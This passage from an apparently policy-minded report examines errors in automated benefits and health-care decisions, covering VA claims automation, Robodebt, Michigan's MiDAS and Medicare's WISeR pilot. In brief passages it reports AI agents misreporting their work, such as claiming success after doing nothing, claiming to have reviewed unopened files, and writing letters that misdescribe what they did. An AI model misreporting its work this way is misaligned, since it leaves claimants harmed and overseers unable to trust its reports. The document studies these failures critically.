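Losses also fall very unevenly. If 12 of the 1,200 people in the earlier example had the same two days in hospital, they would owe about $79,000 between them, and the other 1,188 might owe nothing. Families USA puts the average bill for newborn intensive care at almost $78,000, so one family could lose nearly as much as all 12 people. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents generally, in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. An office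 that tracked only the average loss per error would miss the few very large losses.

Propel has proposed four principles for agents that help with benefits. The agent should label applications as AI-assisted, leave legal statements to applicants unless they have seen the full text, never block applicants' access to their own accounts, and show them every fact that affects eligibility. These principles would have addressed most of the faults in the trial. They would have helped Ms Smith less, because carefully reviewing her form would not have shown her that it was never submitted. A receipt sent by the state directly to her, rather than to her agent, would have helped more if she had known to expect one.

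### What happens when nobody acts

Ms Smith lost her coverage because the default was to close her case. Defaults and the time available to correct a mistake differ across the five fields. The benefits row below is based on Brooks and colleagues and on McKee and Perkins. The other rows describe common patterns, which vary with local law, the insurer, the employer and the landlord.

| Field | What happens by default | When the loss becomes hard to reverse | Who usually notices first |
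|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | In 44 states, Medicaid closes if no renewal information arrives | After about 90 days, when the person must apply again; from 2027, new coverage for expansion adults reaches back one month | The claimant, when a payment or prescription fails |
| Health care | Treatment that needs an insurer's approval does not start, or the patient pays | Within hours or months, depending on the illness | The patient or the clinic |
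| Employment | The application goes no further and the employer fills the post | When another candidate accepts, often within weeks | Often nobody, since a wrongful rejection looks like any other |
| Housing | Another applicant gets the home; a tenant who does not answer an eviction claim can lose by default | Within days for a vacancy; for an eviction, once the tenant has moved out | The applicant or tenant |
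| Immigration | A missed deadline can end an application or let a legal status lapse | Sometimes on the day of the deadline | The applicant or their lawyer, sometimes only when an employer or official checks |

In all five fields, failing to respond tends to count against the affected person. An agent that does nothing but reports success can therefore do as much damage as one that takes a wrong action.

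Errors in hiring are hard to detect because a rejected applicant has nothing to compare the rejection with, whereas a benefits claimant eventually notices a missing payment. Almost every hiring error may therefore lead to a loss before anyone corrects it. A model with a low error rate could do more harm in hiring than a less accurate one in a benefits office with good checks.

### Why a high average score is not enough

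An organization that deploys an agent and wants an error rate for the formula will probably start with a supplier's test score. Most of these scores are averages over single attempts, which can hide a lot of unreliability.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times. The paper used these results to calculate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but met the stricter standard in only 86 percent of groups on average.

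Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole group. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70 percent of the groups (0.978 to the 16th power). It passed 92.4 percent because its errors clustered on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

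An office would need to handle intermittent and consistent errors differently. Running the agent twice on the same case and comparing the answers can expose an intermittent error, but not one that the agent makes every time. A consistent error will recur for every claimant whose papers have the feature that triggers it.

The percentages do not apply to casework, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, and they tested single answers, not agents using tools. Problems with images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. These problems may still matter to offices that receive photographs of pay stubs and letters, because reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills.

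Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on general research tasks and simulated customer service, and measured consistency separately from accuracy. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

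Giving full marks for constant failure makes sense because a predictable failure is easier to manage. If an agent always misreads letters from employers, the office can send those letters to a worker, but if it misreads one in five with no pattern, someone has to check them all. The agents were also sensitive to wording, so a request to "end my plan" might fail where "cancel my subscription" had worked. In customer service, their most common rule violation was making wrong charges or refunds.

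Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable when it works alone. Their evidence comes from two sets of tasks and models released up to mid-2026. The newest models may do better, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. When the agent is an assistant, a person at least has a chance to catch its failures before they take effect.

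### Existing offices also err

The most serious objection to this argument is that it holds agents to a standard that no existing office meets. Even on the easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, people make mistakes. Those who answered the original questions without a calculator or other aids got 90.8 percent right, which is below the best models' single-try score. Nobody tested whether those people would answer correctly 16 times in a row.

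Food assistance had a payment error rate of 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, which amounted to $10.1 billion in over- and underpayments (USDA, 2026). The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) gives the latest figures for households that states turned away or cut off. Nationally, 43.81 percent of these cases contained at least one error, with state rates ranging from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia.

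The 44 percent figure counts late or unclear notices and steps taken in the wrong order, as well as wrong decisions. In 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5 percent, the decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of cases, which is still about one in six. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, misreads the rate when it writes that states with rates above 50 percent have wrongly refused or cut off more than half of eligible people. But FRAC is right that the rate also leaves out some failures. If an applicant is denied because they could not get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the denial counts as correct.

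Many people lose Medicaid because of paperwork. In May 2026, 5.7 million people were due for renewal, according to CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026), which covers Medicaid and the related children's programme. States ended coverage for 15 percent of them, roughly 855,000 people, for procedural reasons such as a missing form. They found only 5 percent ineligible based on a form. Some of the 855,000 had probably found other insurance or no longer qualified, so the figure is not a count of wrongful losses. The procedural share ranged from 4 percent in one state to 46 percent in another, a range so wide that local administration probably explains much of it. Propel reports 17 million procedural losses after states resumed regular renewals following the pandemic.

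None of these rates includes benefits that people qualify for but never claim. Falling caseloads are at best an indirect sign of them. Arizona's food-assistance caseload halved between January 2025 and February 2026, and Georgia's fell by more than half a million people. FRAC blames states for denying eligible people or driving them away, but the 2025 budget act also tightened eligibility rules, so the decline doesn't measure how much money goes unclaimed.

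The objection is a sound reply to anyone who would ban agents because they make mistakes. Suppose staff working alone made errors in 5 percent of the 200,000 renewals and caught 80 percent of those errors in time. The remaining errors would harm 2,000 people, compared with 1,200 in the earlier example with agents. An agent that helped people return their forms could also prevent some of the 855,000 procedural losses of coverage in a month like May 2026, and banning it would then leave those people without coverage.

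The objection is much weaker against containment, because Ms Smith needs a receipt and a quick way to restore her coverage whether an agent, a caseworker or the post office lost her form. The poor record of existing offices also suggests that people catch fewer than the assumed 70 percent of errors, since the office that is supposed to catch an agent's error is often the same one that fails to send notices or answer the telephone.

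An office that adds an agent still has its old backlog, computer systems and automatic case closures. The agent may prevent some human errors, but it also adds its own. To find out whether claimants gain overall, the office would have to process comparable cases with and without the agent, and count wrongful denials and lost coverage as well as payment errors.

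## Benefits: one fault repeated across thousands of claims

Two benefits offices with the same error rate can do very different harm, depending on whether their mistakes share a cause. A systematic error is a fault that produces the same mistake in every case of a certain kind. Scattered errors have no common cause, as when one caseworker skips a line in a file and another mistypes a date.

### The same error rate, different victims

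Suppose two offices each renew benefits for 200,000 people every six months and get 2 percent of the cases, or 4,000, wrong. In the first office, the errors are staff mistakes that could affect any claimant. In the second, software miscalculates the income of everyone who is paid every four weeks instead of monthly, a group that makes up 2 percent of claimants.

At the next renewal, about 80 of the 4,000 people in the first office would suffer a second mistake by chance. In the second office, all 4,000 would suffer the same mistake again, and they would keep losing money until somebody changed the software.

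Both offices would report 98 percent accuracy. A reviewer who read 100 random files from either office would expect to find about two errors, too few to reveal a pattern. The difference would be obvious only if the second office sorted its results by type of case, because the error rate would be 100 percent for people paid every four weeks and zero for everyone else.

The second office's mistakes are easier to repair. Correcting one rule prevents the mistake in all future claims, and a database search finds the people already harmed, whereas the first office has to reopen its files one by one. But the repair can't begin until somebody notices the fault and is willing to act on it. Until then, the share of errors corrected in time, a factor in the earlier harm formula, can stay near zero for the whole group.

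Human errors can also be concentrated in particular offices. The Blaze, a conservative news outlet, quotes a federal watchdog's findings on claims from people exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. The Louisville office, which had a dedicated team, made errors in 8 percent of claims, while rates at other offices reached 40 percent. A veteran's chances therefore depended partly on which office handled the claim. Automation can remove that kind of unfairness, but a fault in the software then affects every office.

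### Survivors' benefits: sound approvals, defective letters

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays benefits to former service members and their families, has used rule-based automation on a large scale for years. Its independent Office of Inspector General (OIG) has audited several of these systems.

VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examines automated decisions on claims for a monthly payment to survivors of people who died from a condition linked to their military service. The software, which doesn't use a language model, extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all of them, the software approves it, starts the payment and produces the letter without staff involvement. All other claims go to staff, as the software cannot deny them.

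The auditors checked 160 of about 8,100 automated approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. All 160 failed to document the evidence properly, usually because they listed only the death certificate. In 145 cases the letter also left out the "favourable findings", the facts VA has accepted in the claimant's favour. Only nine cases had an error that affected the payment. From this sample, VA OIG estimated that at least 8,000 of the approvals had a legal or procedural deficiency, and that at least 2 percent led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million.

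Some press coverage confused these two findings. Every claim in the audit was an approval, and the available evidence supported most of them, but WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) implies that nearly all the families got the wrong result. The $2.7 million that WHQR describes as overpayments also includes underpayments, such as a missing supplement for a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver. A lawyer interviewed by WHQR warned that the system could wrongly reject claims, but the software passes any claim it cannot approve to staff, so only a staff member could wrongly reject one.

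The 2 percent figure probably understates the payment problem. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, so VA OIG reported the lower limit. Its central estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million. In one case the lawyer described, the software approved a claim because the veteran had service-connected hypertension, or high blood pressure, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different disease.

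About 6,500 internal summary sheets listed information in the wrong order, which is unlikely to have hurt anyone. Omitting a favourable finding from a letter is more serious, because such findings bind later VA officials unless there is a clear error. A widow whose letter does not record that VA accepted her marriage could have trouble if another official questions the marriage years later.

VA disputes part of the legal criticism. It says the automated decisions comply with the law, which in its view sets no minimum number of favourable findings. However, staff of the VA service that runs the programme had agreed with the auditors' findings in 2025. They also said that human claims processors often skipped the long explanation that VA's manual then required, so some of the same defects probably occur in manual decisions. VA OIG did not audit a matching sample of manual decisions, so its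 figures cannot show whether the software did worse than people.

### Why VA's own checks missed it

A VA analyst reported in April 2020 that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The service closed the report the same month without changing anything, because it judged that the letter and the decision together mentioned enough documents. The software went on to repeat the fault in thousands of letters. The auditors reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

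VA's routine quality reviews did not reveal the problem again, because the department used a weaker checklist for automated claims. The checklist for staff decisions covers the summary of evidence, the research behind the claim and the overall decision. The one for automated claims covers whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and was right to approve the claim. It leaves out favourable findings and most of what the letter must contain.

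VA defended the difference by arguing that manual checklists are designed to catch "human variance that does not exist" in rule-based automation. Software does avoid the scattered errors people make when they are tired or interpret a rule inconsistently. But if the rule itself is wrong, the software will repeat the error in every case where it applies the rule, and a reviewer who checks only that the software followed its rules will pass them all.

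Congress had little chance of noticing the problem either. The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to explain how its modernisation plans would reflect certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plans VA submitted did not disclose that software was approving some survivors' claims with no human involvement. VA's lawyers regard the principles as non-binding aspirations.

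VA has since revised the checklist and consulted its lawyers again, and VA OIG closed the recommendations on those two points in July 2026. It still lists its main recommendation, to correct the automated decisions and letters, as open. That work depends on moving to a new platform, and VA set a deadline of 31 October 2026 for it.

### Burial costs and blood pressure

An earlier VA OIG audit, *Delays in Pension Automation Updates*, found a systematic error that did cost families money. It covers automated claims for burial expenses between January 2023 and March 2024. The software handled 90 percent of burial allowances and 95 percent of plot allowances correctly, but mishandled 79 percent of claims for transporting the veteran's body. It lacked adequate rules for transport, and VA's manual was inconsistent about it. The software denied some families' claims when it should have passed them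 to a person, and gave other families no decision on transport.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives the totals behind the audit's percentages: 10,300 of 12,500 claims contained an error, and about 2,000 led to underpayments. These came to $1.9 million, or roughly $950 per underpaid claim. Here too, errors were several times as common as financial losses. VA corrected the manual in July 2025 and the software by September. These two changes dealt with a fault that had affected thousands of claims, but they do not by themselves repay the families who had already lost money.

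The third audit examined software that helped staff decide claims from veterans who said their high blood pressure had worsened. The software collected readings and prescriptions from VA medical records into a summary sheet, and a staff member decided the claim. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found missing and inaccurate readings on the sheets, and wrong decisions in 16 of 60 claims.

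VA OIG mainly blamed the wrong decisions on guidance that the project's managers had given to staff, though some later coverage blames the faulty sheets. The guidance differed from VA's manual on how to identify a veteran's predominant blood pressure and on when the evidence was sufficient without a medical exam. A bad instruction that everyone follows can cause systematic errors, just as faulty software can.

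The project's internal reviewers had reported 100 percent accuracy for sheets in which the auditors found defects. A contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined. One manager conceded that the internal reviewers, who specialised in claims, may have been the wrong people to assess automation. VA's general quality programme had checked only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors.

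### Faster decisions and disputed accuracy

The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, reports that VA has since extended this kind of decision support to more than 170 diagnostic codes, the numbers it assigns to medical conditions. The tool, called Automated Decision Support, is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. It uses machine learning to find evidence in a veteran's file and federal records, then summarises it for the person deciding the claim. According to FedScoop, a VA official told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides "every disability claim". This doesn't rule out fully automated approval of survivors' claims, which are a separate benefit.

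VA's average processing time for claims fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in spring 2026, according to testimony in GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. The tool probably contributed, because gathering and interpreting evidence used to take up most of the wait. But VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024 and imposed mandatory overtime in 2025. Comparing claims processed with and without the tool would be misleading, because the tool gets easier cases. Slides published by SOCOM, the US military's special operations command, show that VA sends claims to staff instead if, for example, it has previously denied the same condition or the veteran's service medical records are missing.

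An earlier VA tool may have slowed claims down. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports on a former VA employee who tested a predictive system for classifying claims. VA expected it to save three to five days per decision. He analyzed 716,000 claims and found an average delay of five days, and nine weeks for complicated claims. He alleges that VA put the tool back into use as a new version with the same classifier, then dismissed him. VA withdrew the tool in July 2021 because it probably did not reduce waiting times. In September 2026 an appeals court let his whistleblower case proceed but did not decide whether his allegations were true.

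The dispute over accuracy is partly about what to count. VA staff decided over 94 percent of individual medical issues correctly, but a claim often includes several issues, and only 83.31 percent of whole claims were free of error. The two figures are consistent if a claim has three issues on average and errors fall independently, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.83. VA prefers the issue-level figure because it helps managers locate problems, though the claim-level figure is closer to a veteran's experience. VA completed 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, according to MeriTalk. At the claim-level rate, about 500,000 of them would have at least one error, though not every error changes a payment.

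Both official figures have improved recently. Issue-level accuracy fell from close to 97 percent in early 2022 to 90 percent as new staff took on claims under the PACT Act, and then recovered to 94 percent. It has been below VA's 98 percent target for more than a decade. These figures make it hard to argue that the tool has caused a general collapse in accuracy, though the title of Hogan (2026), *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, might suggest one.

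People who work with these claims say the tool regularly makes mistakes. Jason Anderson, who decided claims for VA until May 2025, told The War Horse that it was "really hit or miss". It let him finish more claims, but he often had to find evidence it had missed. AFGE, a union representing VA staff, complains that automation misidentifies the conditions veterans are claiming and marks some claims as ready to decide when they are not (AFGE, 2026). Employees also told Hogan that the tool's mistakes can lead to benefits being delayed or denied.

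It is difficult to tell how much the tool contributed to the errors because staff are under other pressures too. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that employees risk dismissal if they miss production targets, and that the agency has lost 2,400 claims processors since January 2025. One lawyer suspects that some employees approve whatever the AI has prepared. VA's denial rate rose from 35 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 39 percent in late 2025, which could reflect hasty work, weaker claims or both. Requests for a second review have doubled, but VA is also deciding more claims, and it told Congress that the overall appeal rate has stayed at around 11 percent.

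A senior official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that her auditors find a higher error rate than VA does because VA's internal reviewers use a limited checklist. A systematic error in claims for one condition could also go unnoticed in the national figures. In 2023 a VA official told the auditors that its quality reviews were not designed to produce results for individual disabilities. If the tool consistently missed one kind of test result for a rare disease, nearly every veteran with that disease could receive too little while the national accuracy rate stayed at 94 percent. Publishing error rates by condition, with and without the tool, would do more to settle the argument than another national average.

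Some critics still want to keep the simpler, rule-based systems. The service director of Disabled American Veterans, a large membership group, told Task & Purpose that he supports them for their speed, provided that human oversight is strong enough to spot errors.

### Robodebt, Michigan and the Dutch childcare affair

VA's survivors' benefits system makes most of its mistakes when giving people money. Three older systems, none of which used a language model, took money away, and people had to prove the government wrong to get it back.

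Australia's rule-based Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records. The software divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then had no income and claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging might be unlawful. From 2017, tribunal members overturned individual debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method, so the software kept making the same error in other people's cases.

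The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about four years after the scheme began. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government has refunded or cancelled the debts, paid A$112 million in a first settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

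In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a rule-based system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's and an employer's records differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. It could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud, and the penalty was up to four times the disputed sum. The state stopped these fully automated findings in 2015 but took until 2017 to finish reviewing old cases. It judged that 85 percent of about 40,000 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 in which staff took some part. The state refunded around $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million in a settlement.

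In the Netherlands, much of the fault lay in a legal interpretation that officials applied and courts upheld. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax authority could demand a full year's childcare benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families could owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials chose whom to check partly with a predictive model, which for a time used nationality as a factor. The national ombudsman criticised the practice in 2017, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000, but in 2025 many were still waiting for a decision on further losses.

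### From fixed rules to language models

VA expects generative AI, which includes language models, to take on document intake, classification and even preliminary decisions on disability claims, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office. Systematic errors would remain possible, because language models also get some things wrong every time, as Kelly and colleagues found. An agent can also receive a bad instruction, as VA's staff did on blood pressure, and follow it in every file.

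A language model would probably avoid some of the mistakes that fixed rules make. It is likely to distinguish pulmonary hypertension from hypertension, and it could recognise a claim for transport costs even if nobody had written a rule for it. But if the agency told the model to average a year's income across fortnights, the averaging would be as wrong as before.

Intermittent errors would be harder to repair. If an agent miscalculated four-weekly pay in only a third of cases, the agency could no longer assume that everyone in the affected group was owed money, so it would have to recheck each file. The fix would also be less certain, because a corrected instruction may work only most of the time, whereas a corrected rule applies to every later case.

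A language model's explanations could make errors harder to find. The auditors could easily see that VA's automated letters were incomplete, because they contained vague entries such as "The application". A language model could write a full letter, with form names, dates and favourable findings, that would pass even the stricter checklist but might not describe what the agent had done. Smyth and colleagues showed that agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened. A claimant who received such a letter would have less reason to appeal than one who received a vague letter. Thomas warns that the opacity of generative AI could limit the ability of "users, and even VA, to detect error or misuse".

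Finally, a fixed rule stays the same until someone edits it, so auditors could find the 2020 fault still in place in 2025. A language model can change when its supplier releases an update, and the agency may not notice any difference in behaviour. VA already updates its decision-support tool every six to eight weeks, so a 12-month accuracy rate combines the results of six to nine versions. If one version doubled the error rate from 6 to 12 percent for two months, the annual rate would rise only to 7 percent. To find the people affected, VA would need a record of which version had handled each claim and what had changed between versions, since the new version in the whistleblower's case allegedly contained the same faulty classifier as the old one.

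## Health care: delay, denial and payment for denials

In health care, delay can harm people even when every final decision is right. Unlike a benefits office, which can pay a claimant late, a clinic cannot go back and treat a patient during the weeks she spent waiting.

### Denied, delayed or never requested

In a wrongful denial, an insurer refuses to cover treatment that it should, and the patient can appeal the recorded decision. Delay is the extra wait before a correct approval, and the insurer may still count such a case as a success in its statistics. Sometimes a doctor or patient decides that the paperwork isn't worth the trouble and never requests the care, so the insurer has no record that anyone needed it.

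In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients need approval for an injection. One insurer approves them all but takes four weeks longer than it should, which adds 4,000 weeks of waiting. Another approves 950 at once and wrongly refuses 50, who each need 20 weeks to win an appeal, which adds 1,000 weeks. Ranking the insurers by accuracy alone would put the first ahead, although it adds four times as much waiting. Total waiting time is also an incomplete measure of harm, since a week with a broken vertebra is worse than a week with a stiff back.

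Doctors and patients have reported all of these problems under WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets a spinal injection for back pain every three months. This year he drove two and a half hours for an injection, learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later. He skipped another visit that his clinic wanted for the paperwork. Local News Matters, which republished the story, adds that he may go to Kansas for future treatment. In the same story, a New Jersey doctor's patient was approved only after going to hospital for more expensive care.

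### How WISeR works

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, has rarely required prior authorisation, meaning approval sought before treatment. Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers, uses it widely. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, introduced prior authorisation in traditional Medicare for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include spinal injections, surgery for spinal fractures, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS plans to run the programme, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), until the end of 2031.

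In each state, one private technology company reviews the requests. Prior authorisation is officially optional. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, a doctor can instead treat the patient first and submit a claim. The company then reviews the medical records before Medicare pays, so the doctor risks not being paid for the treatment.

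Software can approve a request without a person. Jeremy Friese, head of Oklahoma's vendor, Humata Health, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval. The other 12 percent have to wait. CMS says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Software is supposed only to support those decisions.

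Little is known about the software. Slides by Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, mention several AI tools, including optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text. It is unclear whether any vendor uses an AI agent, so WISeR is better evidence about how offices use AI in decisions than about how agents behave.

### Medicare's reasons

CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or overuse. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 percent in two years, and a commission that advises Congress had flagged the spinal fracture surgery as overused. Review can also protect patients from the harm of unnecessary surgery. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for WISeR, says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". He also concedes that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse, so most of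 the doctors who must now ask permission have done nothing wrong.

The programme has other safeguards besides clinician review. CMS says the rules on what Medicare covers have not changed, and it expects vendors to answer within 72 hours. A vendor loses its payment for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. The National Law Review reported that by July vendors were starting to issue "gold cards", which exempt doctors with a good record. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think the pilot could save Medicare money.

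### What a denial is worth

Medicare normally pays the contractors that review its claims for the cost of the work, but it pays WISeR vendors a share of "averted expenses", the money it does not spend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the programme. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) puts the vendors' share at up to 20 percent. The records show that a poor quality score, which reflects a vendor's speed and accuracy, cuts its payment rate by only 5 to 10 percent.

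That penalty could be weak. For example, a vendor that handles 1,000 requests worth $1,000 each, correctly denies 200, and receives 20 percent of the savings would earn $40,000. If it also wrongly denied 50 requests and patients overturned ten of those denials, 240 denials would stand and it would earn $48,000. A 10 percent quality penalty would reduce this to $43,200, which is still $3,200 more than it would earn without the wrongful denials.

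The example shows that the quality penalty alone may not make accuracy profitable. It leaves out the cost of reviews and the risk of losing the contract, and it does not show that any vendor has denied care for profit. The incentive to delay is much weaker, because a late answer lowers the quality score and a late approval saves Medicare nothing if the patient still gets the treatment. The payment terms therefore explain wrongful denials more plausibly than late approvals.

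### What the released records show

In September 2026 EFF published about 1,000 pages that CMS had released because of the lawsuit. Status reports from the first months show that vendors missed the 72-hour target for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors denied over 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved.

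The 20,000 denials involve fewer than 20,000 patients, because doctors can resubmit a request. Doctors for one patient interviewed in BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* requested the same injection three times and were denied each time. The total also does not show how many denials were wrong.

In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a second release of more than 800 pages in October. The release includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March. The table draws on Hanson's account of the letters in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

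| Vendor and state | What CMS complained of | The vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients, as CMS wrote on 27 February | Blamed technical faults and a late start, and said its workflows met deadlines from 28 February |
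| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denial that CMS questioned | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | An online portal that was not working by 5 February, the extended deadline, as CMS wrote on 20 February | None in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments and later required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), another law firm's briefing, calls the Virtix action an early test of the agency's oversight. Patients had already been waiting for weeks when CMS took these steps.

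The letters do not show what happened to individual patients. The best public evidence of that comes from hospitals and doctors, who also bear the cost of the paperwork. In April, 16 Washington hospitals told their association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections. An Ohio clinic wrote on a feedback form that patients were calling "crying in pain". Such forms attract people with complaints, so they cannot show how common these delays were.

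### Fewer treatments in the six states

Researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Brown compared health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Their results appeared in the medical journal JAMA. The University of Minnesota's summary, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*, reports that spinal injections fell by 15 percent compared with the trend elsewhere, and the other services under review by about 20 percent. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which suggests that prior authorisation caused the drop.

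The researchers counted only treatments that patients received, so the missing treatments could include some that vendors refused, some still awaiting a decision, and some that nobody requested. Injections were down about 21 percent in the first quarter and 9 percent in the second. Delay could explain part of this recovery, since moving an injection from February to April lowers the first quarter's total and raises the second's. The researchers suggest that doctors also learned what the vendors wanted. Other services recovered much less, from 21 percent down in the first quarter to 18 percent down in the second.

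In *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026), lead author Hannah Neprash says the team cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If it was mostly wasteful, WISeR is working as intended. Her co-author Michael Barnett, a physician, raises the possibility that doctors will adapt until nearly everyone gets the same care as before, leaving extra paperwork as the lasting effect.

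### How much of the harm came from AI

In Ohio, at least some of the early delay probably came from missing software and poor communication. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS kept to the start date, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Yet in March one Ohio provider reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that doctors need to schedule a procedure. It is unclear when the automatic approvals ended, but while they lasted, AI could not have slowed requests by judging them too strictly. Innovaccer's slides also describe large volumes of returned mail and trouble keeping track of medical records sent by mail.

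The effect of staffing is harder to judge. Hospitals reported hiring people to handle the new paperwork. Vendors must have a clinician review every denial, so a vendor with too few clinicians could build up a backlog even if its software worked perfectly.

The best evidence against the AI is a few odd denials. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the vendor refused spinal surgery on the grounds that the patient was numb. An Arizona doctor asked to inject a patient's neck and received a denial that referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that a language model invented or garbled the details. That is plausible, but a hurried reviewer could make the same mistakes. Friese says he has not heard of any such AI errors. If AI did cause these mistakes, the clinicians who are supposed to check every denial missed them.

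EFF's complaint cites figures from Texas as a sign that AI is denying too much care. Officials there reportedly said that 62 percent of requests were approved initially and 84 percent after human review. If the software refused the other 38 percent, people reversed 58 percent of its refusals. But the software may instead have approved the easy cases and passed the rest to a clinician without refusing any, which is how CMS says the system works. The final approval rate is still lower than the 92 percent or more in Medicare Advantage, but CMS picked these services because it expected more of the requests to be unjustified.

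The rushed launch is therefore the best-supported cause of the delays. The payment terms are a reason to look closely at the denials, but nobody has shown that those terms changed a decision, and the AI's contribution is still unknown. CMS could help settle the question by publishing, for each type of service, what the software recommended, what the clinician decided and how many denials patients later overturned.

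### WISeR at the end of 2026

WISeR is still running. GAO ruled in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, because the new process could change which claims Medicare pays. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance. The ruling allowed Democrats to force a vote on repeal, which failed in July along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding for WISeR in June, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme going expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

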